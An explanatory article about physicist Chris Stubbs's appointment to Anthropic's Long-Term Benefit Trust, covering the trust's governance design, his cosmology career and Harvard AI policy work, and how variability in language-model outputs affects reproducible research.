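# Chris Stubbs's appointment to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

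## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and why does Anthropic have one?

On 21 October 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, announced that the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an independent body of up to five trustees who own no shares in Anthropic but elect a majority of its directors. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs took one of two vacant seats.

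### Who a company's directors answer to

A board of directors oversees a company. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, while the chief executive and other senior managers hire and direct the staff. Directors rarely deal with daily business. They influence the company mostly by choosing its leader and making large decisions, such as whether to sell the company.

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors. In the 2023 post that introduced the trust, Anthropic described how this and other mechanisms push directors toward shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders can vote directors out and sue those who breach their legal duties, while customers, employees and the general public have no such rights. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares, so directors gain when the share price rises. Anthropic took no side in the long-running legal debate over whether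 directors may put anyone else's interests ahead of the shareholders'.

A stock market listing adds to that push. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States the company must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the securities markets. The S-1 includes the prospectus, which describes the company's finances, its risks and who controls it. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, five days after it announced Stubbs's appointment, and Anthropic (2026) noted that it could sell no shares until the registration took effect. Trading began on 19 November, according to McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*

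Before it goes public, a company has some choice over who invests in it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, told Vox in 2023 that for investors who cared only about returns, "we just might not be the right company for them to invest in". A listed company can't turn away people who want to buy its shares on the market. Its share price also shows publicly, from day to day, what investors think of its management, and a low price can attract takeover bids.

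In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer to buy Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, because his offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The law gives directors the least room when a company is being sold. In ordinary business decisions, American courts rarely second-guess a board, and directors face more pressure from shareholder votes and the share price than from lawsuits.

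### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic's first protection against this pressure is its legal form as a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the directors of such a corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit written into its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's certificate commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

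Putting those words in the certificate changes what directors may lawfully do. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, as Ortutay recalled, but the motto bound nobody. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, explained the practical effect of the certificate to Time in 2024. A company gains commercially from every extra week its model is the best on the market, while its safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they test it. If the board delayed a model for more tests and the company lost sales, shareholders of a public benefit corporation would find it harder to sue over the decision than shareholders of an ordinary company.

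The form does much less for anyone who thinks the board has neglected the mission. Directors must balance the three interests, but the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Israel called the result "a flexibility, not a mandate", and said he knew of no way for the public to sue to enforce the purpose. Shareholders can sue if they believe the company has struck the wrong balance, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. Delaware also requires the company to report to them on its public benefit, but only every two years, and the report can be kept private. Legal enforcement of the mission therefore depends on shareholders, who benefit from the company's profit. Some may care enough about the mission to sue, but they would have to prove that the board failed to meet a very broad standard. Jill Fisch, a business law professor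 at the University of Pennsylvania, said in the same article that the meaning of socially responsible AI is "just really contestable".

Investors have reason to take even this permissive arrangement seriously. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) said some of them might value the shares less because of it. Anthropic warned in a draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors also have little precedent to go on, because although thousands of American companies have adopted some version of the form, fewer than two dozen trade on a stock exchange.

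### The problem the designers set out to solve

In its 2023 post, Anthropic based its case for going further on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in a transaction. Pollution from a factory is the usual example, and Anthropic added the risk that banks create for the whole financial system. People who deal directly with a company can protect themselves to some degree, as when a worker asks for higher pay or a customer refuses a price. The general public has no contract with the company and so nothing to bargain with. Anthropic concluded that the larger a company's externalities are, the worse the ordinary rules of corporate control will serve the public.

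The post then argued that AI might have larger externalities than any earlier technology, including dangers to national security, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, as well as very large gains in health and safety. Laws and social norms had developed over time to govern other industries with big externalities, but they had yet to catch up with AI. Being a public benefit corporation partly addressed this by allowing directors to weigh such effects, but it didn't make them accountable for doing so. Directors could lose their seats for disregarding shareholders but ran no comparable risk for disregarding the public. The trust was Anthropic's attempt to supply the missing accountability by creating what the post called "a different kind of stockholder", one with a shareholder's power to appoint and remove directors but no financial stake in the result.

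The lawyers who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel described its aim similarly, but with more emphasis on profit. John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the firm Wilson Sonsini, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The founders therefore wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors make money. Anthropic wrote that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in its daily decisions, and that it did not expect the trust to intervene in those. It had in mind rarer and graver situations, in which the trust could, for instance, ensure that the company's leaders had reason to check new models carefully for catastrophic risks, even when a rival might reach the market first.

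Both accounts come from people who built the structure, and they make a stronger case that the problem exists than that the trust will solve it. Economists have long accepted that markets handle externalities badly, but that doesn't show that trustees without shares will handle them well. Having no stake in Anthropic removes one reason to favour profit without, by itself, giving trustees a reason to favour the public, which has no vote on who they are. The design therefore depends heavily on the judgement and character of a handful of people, which is why the choice of someone like Stubbs deserves attention.

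Regulation is the more familiar remedy for externalities. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former directors of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, argued for it in *The Economist* in 2024, in a passage that Time quoted. They praised sincere private efforts but predicted that self-regulation without outside oversight would be unenforceable under the pressure of enormous profits. Anthropic itself called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to other companies.

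### The design of 2023

Anthropic planned for the trust from the start. Its first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company reworked the legal structure and looked for candidates. When it closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its certificate of incorporation to give the committee, now renamed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, its powers.

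Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, a type that Delaware law allows. It has no beneficiaries, unlike an ordinary trust, such as one a parent sets up for a child, in which trustees hold property for particular people who can take them to court if they manage it badly. The trustees of Anthropic's trust must use their powers to serve a stated aim, which is to see that Anthropic responsibly balances the shareholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose and the interests of those it affects. This aim mirrors the company's own.

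The trust has no beneficiaries who could hold the trustees to that aim, so someone else must be able to. Morley and his co-authors explained that the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The general public cannot enforce either the trust's purpose or the company's.

The trust has five seats for voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution serves as administrative trustee, with a few narrow powers that keep the arrangement under Delaware law. Anthropic's board picked the first five voting trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors for one-year terms. The company wanted people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

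The trustees' power over the board comes from a special share, called Class T, that only the trust may hold. The trust cannot sell it and receives no dividends on it, as Vox reported when Anthropic first described the plan. Morley and his co-authors wrote that Class T carried a very small financial claim on the company, but Anthropic later stated in its S-1 that it carried none. The share entitles the trust to elect and remove certain directors, now known as Class T directors. It also entitles the trustees to advance notice of some actions that would significantly change the company. It has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally.

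This gives the trustees only indirect influence over the company's decisions. They choose directors, the directors choose and supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive runs Anthropic. The 2023 post stated explicitly that the board would continue to make the important decisions about powerful AI. The trust's influence would come from directors knowing who had elected them and who could remove them, and from any advice the trustees offered.

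### The original schedule

Anthropic planned to give the trust a majority of the board in stages. In mid-2023 the board had four directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, who represented the holders of common stock; Luke Muehlhauser, who represented the investors in the first main funding round; and Yasmin Razavi, whose seat belonged to the Series C and later investors. Under the plan that Vox described, the trust would first fill a new fifth seat. It would later gain the right to fill Muehlhauser's and Daniela Amodei's seats, giving it three of the five. The investors would keep Razavi's seat.

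Each increase in the trust's power depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised, and the trust was to elect a majority of the board within four years regardless. Anthropic gave two reasons for going slowly. A gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untried structure. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks on its power become more important as its effects on society grow. Because the structure was untried, Anthropic also let shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent by a supermajority vote, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust's powers increased.

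Such arrangements seemed obscure until November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. Anthropic's investors and customers began asking Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Time looked into the question the following year and learned that the trust, which could then elect one of Anthropic's five directors, would be able to elect two in July 2024 and three that November. Both increases would come well within the four-year limit because Anthropic had already raised enough money to trigger them.

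The trustees filled seats later than those dates allowed. Vox had expected them to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce that director, the software executive Jay Kreps, until the spring of 2024. When Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, was joining the board, it noted that his appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority. By then the board had grown from five members to seven, so a majority required four seats instead of three.

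## What did Anthropic announce, and who is Chris Stubbs?

With Stubbs's appointment, the trust had four members and five seats. He joined Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair and head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, who had joined in July. Kahn noted that Stubbs was the first physicist among the trustees. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to take a job at Anthropic.

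### The reasons given

Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for trusting his data when they contradicted "the prevailing wisdom of the field". She said that AI was beginning to change how scientists work, and that she wanted "intellectual honesty, rigor, and commitment to the truth" to shape the technology. Shah cited Stubbs's experience leading "large, complex, collaborative scientific endeavors across academia, government, and the national laboratories".

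In his own short statement, Stubbs wrote that he uses AI tools in his research every day, that as a teacher he has faced some of the hard questions they raise, and that as a grandfather he wants AI to benefit humanity in the long term. He has added little to it since. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he referred a request for comment to Anthropic.

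Anthropic gave somewhat different reasons for its previous choice, Bernanke. When it announced his appointment in July, it said it wanted his help on the effect of AI on the economy and that he would contribute to its economic research. Amodei connected Stubbs with AI's effect on science, but she and Shah mostly recommended him for his habits of mind and his management experience. Appointment announcements are usually flattering, and "rigor" is hard to check, but the claim about prevailing wisdom is easier to check because it refers to a well-documented episode in cosmology.

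### Early experiments on gravity

Stubbs was born in 1958, finished school in Tehran in 1975 and took a physics degree at the University of Virginia. He completed his doctorate at the University of Washington in 1988, working with Eric Adelberger on laboratory tests of gravity. Some physicists then suspected that a weak "fifth force" acted alongside gravity and the other three known forces. Stubbs's thesis experiments found no sign of it and helped rule it out.

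He later joined the MACHO project, a search for dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together. The project tested whether dark matter consisted of ordinary but dim objects, such as burnt-out stars, drifting around the edge of the Milky Way. When such an object passes in front of a more distant star, its gravity bends the star's light and temporarily makes the star look brighter. The team monitored stars for these brightenings and saw too few for dim objects to make up all of the galaxy's dark matter.

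Both projects ended with a negative result. The evidence on the fifth force also favoured the established theory over an exciting new one, so Stubbs's early career doesn't show a taste for contrarian conclusions. That makes the later discovery somewhat more persuasive as evidence of his judgement.

### How exploding stars measure distance

The High-Z Supernova Search Team, which made the discovery Amodei had in mind, wanted to find out how the universe's expansion had changed over time. ("Z" is the astronomers' symbol for redshift, explained below.) Brian Schmidt and Nicholas Suntzeff founded the team in 1994. Stubbs was not among the dozen astronomers on its first proposal for telescope time, but he joined before it published its main result.

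The team relied on type Ia supernovae. In the standard account, each begins with a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun, which gathers material until it reaches a critical mass and explodes. Because these stars explode at about the same mass, they reach roughly the same true brightness. Astronomers can therefore work out a supernova's distance from how faint it looks, much as a driver at night can judge how far away a car is by its headlights.

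However, Mark Phillips, who later joined the team, showed in 1993 that the true peak brightness of these supernovae varied by a factor of three, which was a serious problem for measuring distances. He also found that the brighter ones fade more slowly, so astronomers could estimate a supernova's true brightness from how much it dimmed in the 15 days after its peak. Dust between the supernova and the telescope also dims the light, but it dims blue light more than red, so the team could estimate the loss by comparing brightness in several colours. These corrections reduced the typical error in a single distance from almost 20% to about 7%.

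The second measurement was redshift. Light from a distant galaxy stretches to longer, redder wavelengths as space expands, and the amount of stretching shows how much the universe has grown since the light set out. If the expansion has been slowing down, it was faster in the past, so the universe took less time to grow by a given amount and the light had less time to travel. A supernova at a given redshift would then be relatively close and look bright. If the expansion has been speeding up, the same growth took longer, so the supernova would be farther away and look fainter.

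### The 1998 result

Riess, Filippenko and colleagues, in *Observational Evidence from Supernovae for an Accelerating Universe and a Cosmological Constant* (1998), compared 16 distant supernovae with 34 nearby ones. Ten of the distant supernovae were new. The team found them with a four-metre telescope in Chile by photographing patches of sky twice, a few weeks apart, and subtracting one image from the other to reveal anything new. The searches produced 19 candidates. Spectra, which show an object's light split into its colours and help identify it, confirmed ten as type Ia supernovae. Another was a different kind of supernova, two might not have been supernovae, and the spectra of the other six were too poor to classify.

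The distant supernovae were, on average, 10% to 15% farther away than they would have been in a universe with little matter and nothing to speed up its expansion, so they looked roughly a fifth fainter than expected. A typical distance had an error of about 7%, so a single supernova would prove very little, but an average over 16 is much more precise.

The strength of the team's evidence for acceleration depended on which of two methods it used to estimate distances from the way the supernovae brightened and faded. One method gave 2.8 standard deviations and the other 3.9. If the errors behaved as the team assumed, chance alone would produce deviations that large about once in 200 tries and once in 10,000. Particle physicists usually want five standard deviations before they announce a discovery. The team also found evidence that empty space contains energy that pushes the universe apart.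 That evidence looked far stronger, at seven and nine standard deviations, but only if the team assumed that the universe is geometrically flat.

Averaging doesn't help if something makes all the distant supernovae look faint in the same way. For example, they might have been dimmer from the start because they exploded in younger galaxies with a different chemical make-up, or unusual dust might have hidden part of their light. The team might also have picked an unrepresentative sample. Riess and colleagues estimated the size of each of these effects and several others, and found none that could remove the need for acceleration. They wrote that confidence in the result would depend more on a better understanding of such errors than on finding more supernovae.

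### Why it surprised cosmologists

Gravity pulls matter together, so cosmologists had expected the universe's expansion to be slowing and had set out to measure a quantity they called the "deceleration parameter". The 1998 paper reported a negative value, which meant the expansion was speeding up. The most likely explanation was the cosmological constant, a term that Einstein had added to his equations of gravity and later abandoned. It represents a fixed amount of energy per unit volume of empty space. "Dark energy" is the broader name for whatever causes the acceleration.

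Earlier supernova data had even suggested the opposite. In 1997 a rival group at Berkeley, the Supernova Cosmology Project under Saul Perlmutter, had analysed seven distant supernovae. Assuming a flat universe, it estimated that a cosmological constant made up about 6% of the universe's total energy, with an error wide enough to include zero. Adding one much more distant supernova raised the estimate to 40%, give or take 20 percentage points. The High-Z team's first four supernovae had suggested 65%, with an even larger error. Riess and colleagues took the jump in the Berkeley figures as a sign of how young and volatile the subject was.

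Amodei's description fits the team well. Its members got an answer that few cosmologists expected, looked hard for mistakes and published it anyway. Perlmutter's group published the same conclusion in 1999 from its own supernovae, and the journal *Science* had already named the discovery its breakthrough of the year for 1998. A few years later, *The ESSENCE Supernova Survey* described the accelerating universe as the prevailing view, supported by nearly all the available observations. Publishing the result took intellectual honesty, but the field rewarded those who did it fairly quickly, so the episode is weaker evidence of how Stubbs would behave in a long dispute with people who had money or power at stake.

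His part in it is also hard to isolate. The 1998 paper has 20 authors, listed alphabetically after the first two, so Stubbs's place near the end doesn't show how much he did. He was one of four authors from the University of Washington. The 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Perlmutter, Schmidt and Adam Riess, the paper's first author. Stubbs shared in the 2007 Gruber Prize and the 2015 Breakthrough Prize, which honoured the whole team.

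### Leading the follow-up

Once astronomers accepted that the universe's expansion was accelerating, they wanted to know what dark energy was. Most of the High-Z team moved on to a new survey led by Stubbs, ESSENCE ("Equation of State: SupErNovae trace Cosmic Expansion"). According to *Supernova Cosmology and the ESSENCE project*, the plan was to find and measure 200 type Ia supernovae over five years.

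The "equation of state", written *w*, is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. For Einstein's cosmological constant, *w* is exactly −1 and the energy density never changes. If *w* were a little above −1, dark energy would thin out as the universe grew, and if it were below −1, dark energy would become denser. Either result would have ruled out the cosmological constant, the simplest explanation. The survey's goal was to measure *w* to within 10%.

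This required a steadier routine than the short searches of the 1990s. The astronomers observed for half of every second night during the darker part of the month, typically covering 16 patches of sky in a night, each slightly wider than the full Moon. They also had to keep their measurements consistent from year to year. The survey's first cosmological results appeared in *Observational Constraints on the Nature of Dark Energy* (2007), by Wood-Vasey, Miknaitis and colleagues, with Stubbs third of the 37 authors. By the following year the team had preliminary distances for about 200 supernovae, which were consistent with a flat universe containing dark energy. *Type Ia supernovae and the acceleration of the universe* (2008) predicted that the final value of *w* would probably agree with −1.

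ESSENCE therefore supported the explanation that most cosmologists already favoured. It is at least as useful for judging Stubbs as the more famous discovery, because he ran a large group for years to get a more precise number, with no guarantee that the result would be surprising. It also best matches what Shah praised in him.

### The observatory, JASON and the deanship

Stubbs was also the first project scientist for the telescope in Chile that became the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. A project scientist specifies what a new instrument must be able to measure and checks that the engineers' design can measure it. The observatory began a ten-year survey of the southern sky in the summer of 2026, many years after he held the post. He has continued to work on the errors that worried the 1998 team. He and John Tonry, another member of that team, proposed a way to calibrate a telescope's entire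 optical system, from the mirror to the detector, so that astronomers could measure brightness to within about 1%.

His government experience comes mainly from JASON, an independent group of scientists, most of them academics, who advise US federal agencies on defence and technology. Because they often work with classified material, outsiders can't read much of what they write, and it is difficult to say what Stubbs has contributed. He has also published on arms control under his own name. In 2011 he and the physicist Sidney Drell wrote about how to make fuller use of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory to check on military activity.

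At Harvard he chaired the physics department and then served as dean of science from 2018 to 2024. The dean oversees the science departments of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the university's largest faculty, and handles appointments, budgets and disputes between departments. Stubbs remains on the faculty while serving as a trustee.

### How well the record fits the job

Stubbs's scientific work is more relevant to the trustees' task of advising Anthropic's leaders about the risks of AI than to their task of choosing directors. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities poses some of the same difficulties that the supernova teams faced. The sample is small, the measuring method may be biased, and the testers may hope for a particular answer. Stubbs has spent decades looking for hidden errors, so he should be good at asking how Anthropic knows that a model is safe.

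He would bring less knowledge of the models themselves. His research in physics and astronomy did not involve AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The other trustees did not clearly fill that gap. In July, Anthropic summarized the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. The list did not include AI safety, which Anthropic's 2023 plan had also called for.

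The other gap in Stubbs's experience is corporate governance, which matters more for the trust's main power, choosing directors. As a dean, he had to judge people for senior posts, which is useful practice. But deans don't answer to shareholders, and nothing in his scientific or administrative career involved overseeing a listed company or deciding when to remove someone from its board. His most direct experience of AI policy came at Harvard, where he advised the Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI until shortly before he joined the trust.

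## What has Stubbs done and said about AI?

Stubbs came to AI policy as Harvard's dean of science, a post he held when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By the following summer, he was explaining the technology to science and engineering instructors over Zoom. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), he told them that generative AI could do undergraduate coursework, finish graduate-level physics problems and pass the bar exam. He thought that, in the best case, it could improve teaching and help students master a subject. But a tool that solves almost any textbook problem also makes homework a poor test of what a student has learned.

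That October he put generative AI at the "top of the list" of his challenges as dean. He called it "an extremely powerful tool" and "a seductive shortcut for time" in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Sciences Dean Stubbs Says Generative AI is ‘Top of the List’* (2023).

### Advising the dean

By February 2024 Stubbs was also advising Hopi Hoekstra, who leads the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, on AI. It isn't clear when he began. He kept the role after his deanship ended that summer, and his title later became senior adviser on generative AI. In *Harvard Science Dean Christopher Stubbs Reflects on Tenure, Gives Advice to Successor*, he told Frumkin and Peng that he would explain to Hoekstra, who made the decisions, why the faculty needed to change something, set out the alternatives and recommend one.

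The faculty had issued its first public guidance on AI in courses in the summer of 2023, through its Office of Undergraduate Education. The Harvard Crimson reported that the guidance offered professors draft wording for three policies: a "maximally restrictive" one, a "fully-encouraging" one and a mixture of the two. The office did not impose a single rule, which suited a faculty where writing and programming professors might reasonably want different ones, but students had to keep track of each course's policy. One senior complained to the newspaper that the university had pushed the responsibility onto individual classes.

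It is uncertain how much of that first document was Stubbs's work. Hoekstra later credited him more generally with helping to design guidance on AI for faculty and researchers. At a university symposium in January 2024, where he gave a keynote, he said Harvard was "stumbling to formulate the right kinds of questions to guide our work" (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

In spring 2024 Stubbs and his colleague Logan McCarty introduced an undergraduate course called "Rise of the Machines? Understanding and Using Generative AI". Stubbs had told Frumkin and Peng that Harvard had an opportunity to teach people to use such tools "in an ethical and responsible way". At the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, he worked on bringing generative AI into teaching and scholarship.

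In early 2026, the Harvard Data Science Initiative and the Faculty of Arts and Sciences ran three introductory workshops for researchers, described in the initiative's *Generative AI for Scholarship* (2026). The first introduced Google's Gemini tools, the second covered programming with AI, and the third taught researchers to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run programs. Five more advanced sessions were to follow. Stubbs seems to have helped with the series, because some of its materials are hosted on a web account that appears to be his.

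### How Harvard came to offer Claude

Harvard researchers could already use Claude through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. One of the workshop guides, the Harvard Data Science Initiative's *Setting Up Anthropic API Access for Harvard Users*, explained how to charge this use to a research account. Project heads were responsible for the whole bill, and the guide urged them to set a monthly spending limit before they started. Most students had no research account, but the faculty had provided them with ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for universities.

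On 28 April 2026 the Crimson reported that the faculty would adopt Claude. According to a summary of that report in Claw Times, Stubbs said the reasons were cost and low student use of ChatGPT Edu. "The uptake among undergraduates was far less than we anticipated," he said. Many students had stayed away because they thought the university was using the accounts to catch plagiarism. Stubbs denied this and said the accounts were meant to give all students equal access, including those who couldn't pay for a subscription.

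Stubbs, Jelinkova and Thornber (2026) told Harvard staff and students in *Expanded Access to Generative AI Tools at FAS* that the faculty was taking no tools away. Klara Jelinkova is the university's chief information officer and Karen Thornber runs its teaching centre. ChatGPT users could keep their accounts if they submitted a request form by 15 June. HUIT Academic Technology's *ChatGPT Edu for FAS Faculty, Students, and Staff* added that OpenAI accounts would need administrative and budgetary approval after June. Claw Times described the change as an end to ChatGPT Edu after June, but ChatGPT remained available to people who requested it and had the cost approved.

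The letter did not mention Claude by name. It covered faculty, undergraduates, PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and staff, in engineering and in arts and sciences, and encouraged each person to choose one platform where possible. Everyone could still use Gemini without requesting access. Stubbs and colleagues called the arrangement a pilot and said the faculty might adjust access depending on demand and resources. A spokesman had told the Crimson not to expect a long-term commitment to any one company.

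The terms for Claude itself come from Harvard University Information Technology (HUIT), the central computing department. HUIT's *Anthropic Claude* lists most of Harvard's schools as eligible, and each school approves its own users. HUIT offers a standard licence for everyday work and a premium one for people who expect to use Claude heavily every day. The premium licence has higher usage limits and includes the more powerful Claude Fable 5. Anthropic isn't allowed to train its models on what Harvard users type, and Harvard can't read their conversations, which should reassure students who were suspicious of the ChatGPT accounts.

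HUIT also limits the use of Claude Cowork, which carries out, with little supervision, tasks such as summarizing documents. Users must watch its sessions and may not give it data from the two most sensitive of Harvard's five classes, which include Social Security numbers. Each licence has a monthly cost, but the total Harvard pays Anthropic does not seem to be public.

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so Harvard would be a small customer even if everyone eligible took a licence. According to Claw Times, Anthropic would gain more by getting researchers and graduate students used to its tools. Stubbs helped to secure the access, as Hoekstra acknowledged, but no public account shows that he chose Anthropic on his own or negotiated the price.

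### His departure and successor

Hoekstra announced on 1 October 2026 that Stubbs was stepping down as senior adviser, 20 days before Anthropic announced that he had become a trustee. He remained a professor and a member of the faculty's committee on generative AI. The Harvard Crimson reported that his successor, the astronomer and physicist Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic.

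These links are relevant to Stubbs's independence as a trustee, but ties between Harvard professors and AI companies are common. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also works at OpenAI, and the physicist Michael Brenner does AI research for Google. Both hold professorships under a scheme that Harvard created in 2024 to help faculty keep such ties. In 2024, Stubbs played down departures to industry, telling Frumkin and Peng that Harvard lost far more people to other universities than to companies.

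### What he thinks AI is good for

Stubbs speaks about AI mainly as someone who uses it. In the Crimson's "Fifteen Questions" interview of March 2026, he said that AI had "transformed" his work by speeding up quantitative research. In Harvard Magazine's *AI @ Harvard* (2024), he described using AI to automate tasks, write code, analyse data and predict the wind speed at a telescope in Chile, where strong wind blurs the images.

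He is also used to working in fields he never formally studied, which may matter for a trustee with no background in AI research. In the Harvard Department of Astronomy's *Astronomy and dinosaurs are the gateway drugs for science for young people* (2026), he says he became a Harvard professor of astronomy without ever taking a class in the subject.

His enthusiasm has limits. In December 2025 he led a faculty seminar on whether generative AI would bring science "an impending collision or grand opportunity". In his abstract (Harvard Department of the History of Science, *Christopher Stubbs*, 2025), he asks what happens as AI systems move "further upstream in the scientific workflow", toward early decisions such as what to measure and how to analyse it. He promised astrophysics examples of the technology's usefulness and its "(current)" limitations. The word "current" suggests he expected some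 of those limitations to fade.

For the seminar, he circulated an unfinished article, "Generative AI and the Scientific Method – an Impending Collision?" It may be an early version of the work Anthropic mentioned when it appointed him. Kahn reported that the company said Stubbs had recently written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when models can give different answers to the same question. Neither Anthropic's description nor the seminar abstract gives his reasoning in detail, but other researchers have studied the problem closely.

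### Why a model's answers vary

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Suppose a model is about to name a statistical method and gives "mean" a probability of 60% and "median" 40%. If a scientist asks the same question ten times, about four of the answers will use the median, and the rest of each answer will build on the method chosen.

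A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answers should be identical, but *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) notes that they sometimes differ. One cause is that computers round numbers as they calculate, and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order each time. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in rounding can decide which one the software picks.

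Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the answer, as can an update to the model. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026), written by scientists preparing to study dark energy with the Rubin observatory, lists both problems alongside randomness and says they conflict with science's need for results that other people can verify and repeat.

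AI agents carry out many steps by themselves, so their results have more opportunities to diverge. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), physicists gave an agent the same description of an experiment 30 times and compared the research plans it wrote. The plans shared a core of physical models and methods but differed in what they added to it. One likely reason is that the agent found different scientific papers each time it searched.

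### How the variation changes a result

This can matter when a scientist asks the model to choose the method of analysis, because the findings may change, but not when the model corrects the grammar of a finished paper in two slightly different ways.

Here is an invented example close to Stubbs's own use of AI. An observatory wants to know how much wind blurs its images, and will build a windbreak if the wind adds more than 0.2 arcseconds (a small unit of angle) of blur. On five calm nights the blur measures 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 arcseconds, an average of 0.8. On five windy nights it measures 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.4.

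An astronomer asks an AI model to analyse these numbers. In one run, the model averages all five windy nights and gets 1.2, so wind adds 0.4 arcseconds and the observatory should build. In another run, it attributes the 2.4 reading to a faulty focus and leaves it out. The remaining four nights average 0.9, so wind adds only 0.1 and the observatory should not build. A third run keeps every reading but compares medians, the middle values, and also gets 0.1.

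All three methods are defensible, and the numbers don't show whether the 2.4 was a fault or a real gust. If the astronomer saves the code from the first run, anyone can rerun it and get 0.4 every time. That makes the result reproducible in a narrow sense, but readers can't tell that the same request might have produced the opposite advice. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal this either, because it covers scatter in the measurements, not the choice between methods.

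Real tests have found the same thing. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a realistic data analysis task, with two versions of the request and four temperatures, and ran each of the 48 combinations ten times. Identical settings sometimes produced substantially different estimates, and even at zero temperature some differences were large enough to change the answer to the research question.

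In another case, described in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), researchers asked a model five times in one day whether a manufacturer's documents met a requirement for testing blood glucose meters. Two of the answers cited the same document but relied on different studies within it and reached opposite verdicts. The other three answers were that the model could not tell.

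Human analysts disagree too, as Cui and Alexander pointed out, and scientists have coped with that. In 1998, the High-Z team's two methods gave evidence of different strength for the accelerating universe, and the team published both. AI creates a new problem because someone can use it to repeat an analysis many times in an afternoon and report only the version they like. But fast repetition can also help scientists measure how much the answer depends on the choice of method, which would take months with human teams.

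### Possible remedies

It isn't clear which remedies Stubbs favours. The simplest is to keep the data, the exact request, the version of the model and the code it wrote, so that others can at least retrace the steps. A scientist can also settle on the method before seeing the results, or run the analysis many times and publish the spread of answers. In the windbreak example, if some runs gave 0.4 and others 0.1, the astronomer would know to go back and find out what happened on the fifth night.

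None of this guarantees a correct result. A model can consistently make the same mistake, so someone still has to check the method. Consistency is also hard to measure. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* ranked eight model versions by consistency but found that its own evidence couldn't support the full ranking.

The problem also affects Anthropic's safety tests of its models. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the fiftieth attempt, so a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. A trustee who has thought about reproducibility should know to ask how many times the company ran a test and how much the results varied.

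### Catastrophic risk, alignment and pace

Stubbs does not appear to have published anything on catastrophic risk from AI, on alignment or on how quickly companies should develop more powerful models. The closest he has come is his statement on joining the trust, in which he hoped that AI would benefit humanity in the long term. Most people would share that hope, whether they want to halt the development of advanced AI or speed it up.

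Stubbs's public comments about AI deal with students, researchers and the reliability of scientific results. They give little idea of whether he would support directors who wanted to delay a profitable model because of a safety concern. He may well have views that he has kept private or expressed in his advice to the government.

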